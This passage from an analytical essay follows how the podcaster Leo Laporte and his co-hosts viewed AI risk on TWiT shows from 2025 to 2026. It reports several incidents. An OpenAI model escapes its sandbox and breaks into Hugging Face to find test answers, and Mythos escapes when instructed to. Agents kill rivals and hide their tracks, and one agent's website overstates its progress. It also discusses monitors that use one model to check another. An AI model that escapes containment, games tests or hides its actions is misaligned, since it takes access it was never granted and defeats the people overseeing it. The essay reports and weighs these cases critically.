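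If more computing power keeps producing more capable systems, as Laporte argued, superintelligence becomes more likely, which is what the warnings assume. He also reasoned that a very large benefit justifies going on even when nobody knows whether it will come, but the same reasoning justifies precautions against a very large, uncertain loss. To accept only the first conclusion, he would need a reason to think catastrophe much less likely than the benefit, and he gave none.

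He may have preferred not to guess. The previous week he had told Nick Foster, a designer who had written a book about how people think about the future, that he couldn't predict it and so wouldn't try. Foster said that giving up didn't seem like a good answer, and that rapid change was a reason to think about the future more.

### Science fiction, ideology and marketing

In his book, Foster criticizes lazy references to science fiction in talk about the future. Laporte told him he had often made a similar point, that "a lot of what people like Elon Musk do is based on sci fi", and that they were trying to recreate the fantasies they had read as children. Foster agreed, and said that technology leaders use science fiction as a substitute for real imagination. Laporte was criticizing what such people build, but in March 2023 he had wondered whether films also explained the fear of AI. Musk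 is known both for what he builds and for fearing AI. In either case, the origin of an idea proves little about its merit. Musk may have got his interest in Mars from novels, but engineers still have to judge his rockets on their engineering.

Jarvis made the broader charge that "doomsters", longtermists and others had taken talk about the future to a "Looney Tunes end", and he asked Foster how to get back to a sane view. The transcription software rendered one of his words as "test realists", but it was almost certainly "TESCREALists". Critics use the acronym TESCREAL for a family of movements that includes transhumanism, belief in the singularity and longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority. Jarvis was making the moral panic argument and naming these movements as the source of the panic. Foster did not accept this, saying that many people had big fears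 about AI "for quite good reason", as others had for their excitement. Laporte contributed only a joke about the pub that Foster's father goes to.

The computer scientist Cal Newport gives a more careful version in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* He traces the idea to overlapping subcultures of the early 2000s that tried to apply extremely rational thinking to improving themselves and the world. He argues that in some AI safety circles the arrival of superintelligence has become an article of faith. By comparison, he says, biologists would ask a colleague who worried about living dinosaurs why anyone should expect them soon. Newport is right to demand a reason. Aguirre had offered Martineau one, the trend in capabilities and investment, and a critic has to show what is wrong with it. The idea's history also includes Kurzweil, so if that history discredits the fear of superintelligence,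 it should equally discredit the hope that Laporte found so inspiring.

Others suspect that companies call their products dangerous as marketing, to show investors how powerful those products are. The idea came up indirectly on *This Week in Tech* in May 2024, when Dan Patterson, a former journalist working for a company that detects misinformation, said that OpenAI had done "a masterful job of manipulating expectations" and mentioned its safety board in the same remark. Several of OpenAI's safety staff had left that week, including its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Parr said that the superalignment team, which had worked on controlling superintelligence, no longer really existed.

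Laporte called the departures "the other shoe that dropped this week" and promised to discuss them after GPT-4o. He called the people leaving the "trust and safety team", a name usually used for staff who handle abuse by users. When Parr remarked on the timing, Laporte asked whether it had to do with their stock options. Parr thought it was ordinary public relations, since a six-month gap kept people from connecting the exits with the attempt to remove Altman the previous November. The timing of an announcement may well be public relations, but it is harder to see the resignations themselves as advertising for OpenAI.

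The marketing theory does not easily explain the wider group of people giving the warnings. Aguirre's institute was founded in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and the subcultures that Newport describes are older still. Nate Soares had worked in the field for over a decade when he and Yudkowsky published their book, according to Clearer Thinking. Hinton left Google to speak freely. These people do have some interests of their own, since non-profits need donors and authors like to sell books. But they are asking companies to slow down or stop, which is an unlikely way to promote those companies' products.

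Executives who warn about their own products are a harder case, and it makes sense to discount their word. But their motive is only a reason to check the claim and doesn't show that it is false.

Laporte himself was more suspicious of the companies' promises than of their warnings. When Altman wrote in September 2025 that ten gigawatts of computing power might let AI cure cancer, Laporte responded, "Cure cancer? Really, Sam?" Minutes later, he cited a cure for cancer in his own case for scaling. He also saw possible mixed motives in OpenAI's plan to start guessing users' ages. Parents were suing the company over their children's self-harm, and Laporte thought it was trying to protect itself "and maybe to protect teenagers as well".

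Laporte was even warmer about Anthropic, which he said "really seems to care about AI safety". Jarvis objected that Anthropic defined safety "in doomer terms". As evidence, Laporte cited a Semafor report that Anthropic had annoyed the White House by refusing to let agencies use its models to surveil American citizens. A company's willingness to act against its own interests is fairly good evidence of sincerity. But this refusal was about surveillance, so Laporte's approval doesn't show that he shared Anthropic's fears about superintelligence.

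Laporte feared governments using AI to repress people. A week later he also worried about the Social Security Administration using it to decide who gets benefits, and said there might be more bad uses of AI than good ones. This is close to Martineau's concern with present harms. She had asked Kurzweil what would stop parts of the economy from collapsing as companies replaced their workers, and she wanted to know what society was getting for its money. Laporte accepted that the harms were real, but he did not agree with her that the investment was unwise, or with Jarvis that a company's talk of danger was a symptom of ideology.

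### The week of the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025, according to Book Club with Michael Smerconish's *Nate Soares* (2025). Laporte recorded episode 837 the next day, and nobody mentioned the book in almost two and a half hours. The programme came closest to the book's subject when Martineau brought up the website of the Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers, a parody whose imaginary researchers can't agree on whether a misaligned superintelligence would destroy humanity or merely enslave it. Laporte switched off a security setting on his computer to look at the site, helped her invent an institute of her own, and said he liked the combination of "mercy and power". The site is a fair joke about a field with many institutes, but it doesn't address the book's argument.

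On 24 September Jarvis asked Steven Levy, who was back as a guest, where he stood on the "doomsters". Levy expected AI to get significantly better but didn't know what superintelligence was supposed to mean. Laporte told Levy he didn't "have to be a doomer" to have concerns and asked whether he had any. Levy talked about lost entry-level jobs, automated hacking and students who let AI do their learning. The book did not come up in that interview either, and no comment on it by Laporte in 2025 has been found.

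On 12 November, Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired, was the guest on TWiT's *Pregnant With 83 Digital Assistants* (2025). The episode notes advertise an unfiltered debate about why most fears of AI might be missing the bigger picture, and include the question of whether AIs are really "alien minds". The notes do not include Laporte's side of the debate.

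## Laporte's response to more capable AI systems in 2026

On 8 April 2026, Laporte opened *Intelligent Machines* by discussing Mythos, a model that Anthropic was keeping from the public. "They say it's too dangerous to be released. Is it?" he asked in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 865 transcript* (2026), before turning to his guest, the security specialist Daniel Miessler. On 22 July, in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 880 transcript* (2026), he dismissed a story that Mythos had escaped from its sandbox. Paris Martineau vaguely remembered the story as being about a model that broke out to order a sandwich. Laporte told her that the model was Anthropic's and that the story was "definitely marketing", because Anthropic had told Mythos to escape.

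Because Mythos was instructed to escape, its escape is evidence that it could do so, but not that it would have done so unprompted. Laporte had excused Microsoft's Bing chatbot on similar grounds in 2023. But a model that can escape on request is still dangerous if the wrong person makes the request, and calling the story marketing does not address that danger.

If it was marketing, it went badly for Anthropic. Laporte's guest in July was Nate B. Jones, a former head of product at Amazon Prime Video who makes daily videos about AI. Jones said that people he knew at Anthropic were unhappy because they had lost control of their launch. The White House made the company withdraw Fable, a public version of Mythos with extra filters, for about three weeks, and rivals had caught up by the time it returned.

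### The break-in at Hugging Face

Mythos came up that day only as a comparison. Laporte had opened the programme by saying that things were "starting to get weird", because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face by itself. OpenAI had been testing it on computer-security problems, inside a sandbox and without most of the usual guardrails. Instead of solving them, the model escaped the sandbox, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where the answers were.

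Laporte first asked Jones how much of this was "marketing and hype from OpenAI". Jones thought OpenAI was putting the best face it could on an accident, and pointed out that this time nobody had told the model to escape. Laporte called that "an important distinction". After Jones had explained the rest, Laporte decided the story wasn't really about marketing. "It's really an unexpected behavior," he said. His reason for dismissing the earlier Mythos story did not apply here, so he did not dismiss this one.

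Martineau thought "unexpected" was too generous. Two days earlier, OpenAI had said that it had seen powerful models try to leave their sandboxes during long unsupervised runs, so she wondered why the company hadn't told this one to stay inside its sandbox. Jones answered that OpenAI had deliberately left out such limits to learn what the model could do. He said the company had bet that the systems around the model would contain it, "and they were wrong".

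Jones did not regard this as the doomsday scenario. Repeating a point he had seen on X, he said that in such a scenario a system picks a target outside its original goal, such as a nuclear power plant. This model was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it and treated a break-in as an acceptable way to achieve it.

The distinction is valid, but less comforting than Jones made it sound. A system that targeted a power plant for reasons of its own would support Yudkowsky's claim that training can produce aims nobody intended, while one that does its assigned job by unwanted means supports Hinton's argument about sub-goals, which also ends in catastrophe. Jeff Jarvis, who has little patience with such warnings, saw the resemblance at once. "You told me to make paperclips, I made paperclips," he said, referring to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI given only that instruction turns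 the whole world into paperclips.

The break-in supports only the first part of Hinton's argument. Access was useful to the model, so it got access that nobody had granted it, as Hinton expects capable systems to do. He also expects them to become able to keep control when people try to take it back, which did not happen here. Hugging Face noticed the break-in, worked out what the model had done and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure.

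Laporte and Jones spoke of a single model searching for test answers. By September, Hinton was citing hundreds of agents that had worked out how to cooperate and had hidden their actions from the researchers. Hinton's version brings the case closer to the second part of his argument, though people still discovered what the agents had done.

Episode 880 also covered an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, that made no progress on its job of growing sweetcorn and selling it at a New York market in early August. The front page of the project's website described the corn as "planted and growing" in Iowa, but Martineau found one emergency after another in the agent's log and no purchase of seed. She thought the agent had got stuck in a loop of emails. Laporte blamed the man who had set it up, not AI, and thought the main problem was that the agent "couldn't get any human to do it". Hinton expects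 a capable system to talk people into acting for it, but this one apparently could not hire a farmer. One hobby project can't refute him, but it shows how uneven these agents' abilities were that summer.

### "The explosion point"

A week later, on 29 July, Laporte was more impressed by the break-in. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 881 transcript* (2026), he called it "the most interesting thing that's happened in AI yet". He described the model as relentless, citing its more than 17,000 separate actions over several days. When Jarvis objected to the word "hack", arguing that nobody had forbidden the model to do it and that the word treated the model like a person, Laporte told him, "Don't make apologies for it."

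Laporte did go on to agree that the model had simply found a path. In 2023 he had made Jarvis's complaint himself and used it to argue that people were giving AI too much power. Now he could accept that the model meant no harm and still think it had done something serious. That is an improvement on his earlier position, since Hugging Face had to clean up after the intrusion whether or not the model knew it was doing wrong.

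Later in the programme, Laporte introduced an article in which the security writer Bruce Schneier proposes a "genie coefficient", a measure of the gap between what people ask an AI system for and what they get. A genie grants the wish as worded, and "just like a genie, AI is going to screw you", Laporte said. Jarvis connected this with the break-in. Laporte agreed and joked about the paperclips, "So what if I consumed all the matter in the entire universe?" He had seen that the break-in and the end of the world had the same structure, but he did not ask how far one makes the other more likely.

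Henry Blodget, the founder of Business Insider and a guest on Laporte's show, said that he worried less about jobs than about AI systems that "escape the sandbox and do catastrophic damage to humanity". Laporte asked him not to bring that up because they would discuss it later in the show. By then Blodget had left, and the hosts talked mostly about how the break-in had worked and what the companies stood to gain.

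Laporte's opinion of what AI could do had changed a great deal since he asked whether it was a parlor trick. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic had used Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. Laporte thought this settled whether AI could do creative work, almost the same question he had put to Steven Johnson in 2023. He reasoned that AI had no existing answer to copy. Jarvis replied that it was only a logic puzzle. At the end of that episode, Laporte paid tribute to John C. Dvorak, the columnist who had brought him into technology broadcasting and who had just died. He said he had learned from Dvorak that one can "rarely go wrong by saying a new technology is crap", a rule he had stopped following with AI.

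By 29 July Laporte was saying that progress had become exponential and that "we're at the explosion point". He was explaining to Martineau why so much was happening at once, including the break-in, new Chinese models and lobbying in Washington, not warning that disaster was near. He expected the pace to continue, but sounded less cheerful about it than he had with Ray Kurzweil, when he was excited about the singularity. He said "Jesus" after reading out Sam Altman's recent comment on a podcast that the singularity had more or less arrived and would be "hugely positive".

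### Laporte's own agents

In 2025 Laporte mostly used AI as a search engine. In 2026 he was rebuilding his company's twelve-year-old system for selling advertisements with a team of AI agents. Fable wrote the plans, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol criticised them, and other companies' models reviewed the work. He gave the agents names and a shared mailbox, and divided the job into pieces that a person could check. The agents also spoke to him through loudspeakers around the house until his wife, Lisa, asked him to turn them off.

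He wanted the voices so that he would know when an agent had finished or got stuck, but the agents used so much jargon that he could not follow them. "I don't understand it. I really don't," he told his co-hosts, adding that users had to tell their agents to pretend they were talking to a five-year-old. Hinton would also use the image of a five-year-old that November, for people trying to supervise a superintelligence. Laporte's arrangement was harmless because Lisa and a colleague could judge the new sales system by using it, and they told him what was wrong with it. That check gets weaker as agents do work that their users are less able to judge.

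Martineau asked whether the agents might only be pretending to work. Laporte wouldn't suggest that they were, but his main protection against it was to have one model check another. Jones had recommended the same thing on 22 July. He said developers should set a second model with a different goal to watch the first, rather than make the first less determined to reach its goal, because that determination makes it useful. This is sensible advice for catching mistakes, but it would protect less well against models that misbehaved together. Laporte's use of models from rival companies probably helps with that.

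### Whom to trust

As Laporte came to see AI systems as more capable, he trusted the people who made them less. In September 2025 he had praised Anthropic for caring about safety. On 29 July 2026 he named Dario Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as the "3 arch villains in charge of AI", and said that nobody could trust their statements, or those of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, because they all had interests of their own. He now saw the companies' warnings as excellent marketing, and repeated a joke comparing them to Oreo announcing that its cookies were dangerously good.

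The companies' leaders were then on their way to Washington, and Laporte reported that they were telling the government "there ought to be a pause". He began to object that people had heard this language before, but Jarvis interrupted and he never finished. Jarvis believed that both companies wanted rules written to suit themselves. He also attacked a proposed law that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security switch off a dangerous AI system. Jarvis pointed out that for days nobody had known whose system was attacking Hugging Face, but Laporte did not join in his criticism of the law.

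Later in the same episode, Laporte discussed a danger he did not treat as marketing. He read from an Axios article reporting that AI leaders, when asked privately what worried them most, nearly all named a killer pathogen that would spread too fast to stop. The hope was that guardrails would block anyone trying to make one, and that AI would also help produce defences. Laporte called this "probably not a good hope" and added, "I don't know how we solve this." It was the gravest thing he said about AI that summer, though it concerned a person using AI as a weapon rather than a system that nobody could control.

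Three weeks later he questioned his own enthusiasm for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in light of the same danger. He relied on them heavily. He liked that they were cheap, regarded American efforts to keep them out as protectionism, and had praised a speech by Xi Jinping in favour of sharing them. Hugging Face had needed one to investigate the break-in, because guardrails stopped the leading American models from helping with security work.

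On 19 August, in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 884 transcript* (2026), Jarvis dismissed Amodei's talk of risk as part doomer and part marketing, and Laporte offered him "the counterargument". If downloadable models became as good as Mythos and could help people make biological weapons, no one could recall them. Laporte said that if he were a bad guy he would be downloading them already, and asked whether that wasn't a bigger risk than a company with an address in San Francisco. He was arguing a case, as he often does, and did not say that he would give the models up. His case is still strong, and Jarvis's reply that Anthropic's own models are a black box is a reason to worry about those models too.

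### Warnings in August

Laporte's guest on 19 August was Dan O'Dowd, who has spent decades writing software for military aircraft. O'Dowd warned that hackers could shut down the American power grid and that mass starvation would follow within weeks. O'Dowd makes the kind of software he wants the grid to use, but Laporte did not ask whether the warning was marketing. Instead, he supported it by citing Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, as "a proof of concept". After the interview Laporte joked, "I hope we survive", referring to the threat to the grid rather than to AI.

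Laporte also admired O'Dowd's methods. O'Dowd's engineers review the same code up to a hundred times, and anyone who wants to use a risky instruction has to defend it before a panel. Yudkowsky complains that nobody builds AI to the standards of an ordinary bridge, and O'Dowd's company shows what such standards look like in software. Those standards require somebody to understand every line of code, which is impossible with an AI system that nobody wrote line by line. O'Dowd refuses to use AI for this work because he finds it too erratic.

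Laporte was much less receptive when he turned to Anthropic's latest risk report. "I don't know why they do this," he said. The company now rated the chance that its models would develop behaviour in conflict with their guidelines as low, up from very low. Laporte also described agents that had killed off rival agents and covered their tracks. In July he had told Jarvis not to make apologies for a similar system, but when Jarvis now said that a model cannot cheat because it doesn't know what cheating is, Laporte replied, "That's right."

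They then discussed Altman's decision to delay new models because of alignment problems. Laporte wondered if it was marketing, and Jarvis was sure it was. Laporte then suggested that Altman might fear the treatment the White House had given Anthropic, and noted that OpenAI was "actually slowing down their training". Both of Laporte's explanations treat the alignment problems as a pretext. A simpler possibility after the break-in was that OpenAI had found something wrong and wanted to fix it. Martineau came closest to raising this when she asked whether the slowdown had to do with OpenAI's own safety rules. She had said in July that those rules called for a halt after an incident like this one.

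On the question of who should control AI, Laporte was drawn to an essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders. They proposed that the United States turn OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories if investors gave up on them. Jarvis and Martineau liked the national laboratory idea but would have let the two companies fail. Laporte wanted to keep their technology and thought the scientists at the existing laboratories "perhaps could be trusted with AI". A few minutes later he said people no longer trusted government either.

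The essay also returned to AGI, which Laporte had wanted everyone to forget in 2024. He now called the pursuit of it "a pipe dream, probably". If AGI was possible, he said, "we'll get there regardless", and if it was impossible, that didn't matter, because AI had already proved so valuable. This reasoning leaves out the case that worries people who fear extinction, in which AGI arrives and nobody can control it. Laporte had come to believe that AI could make mathematical discoveries, break out of a laboratory and perhaps help someone start a plague, but he gave no sign of expecting it to cause human extinction.
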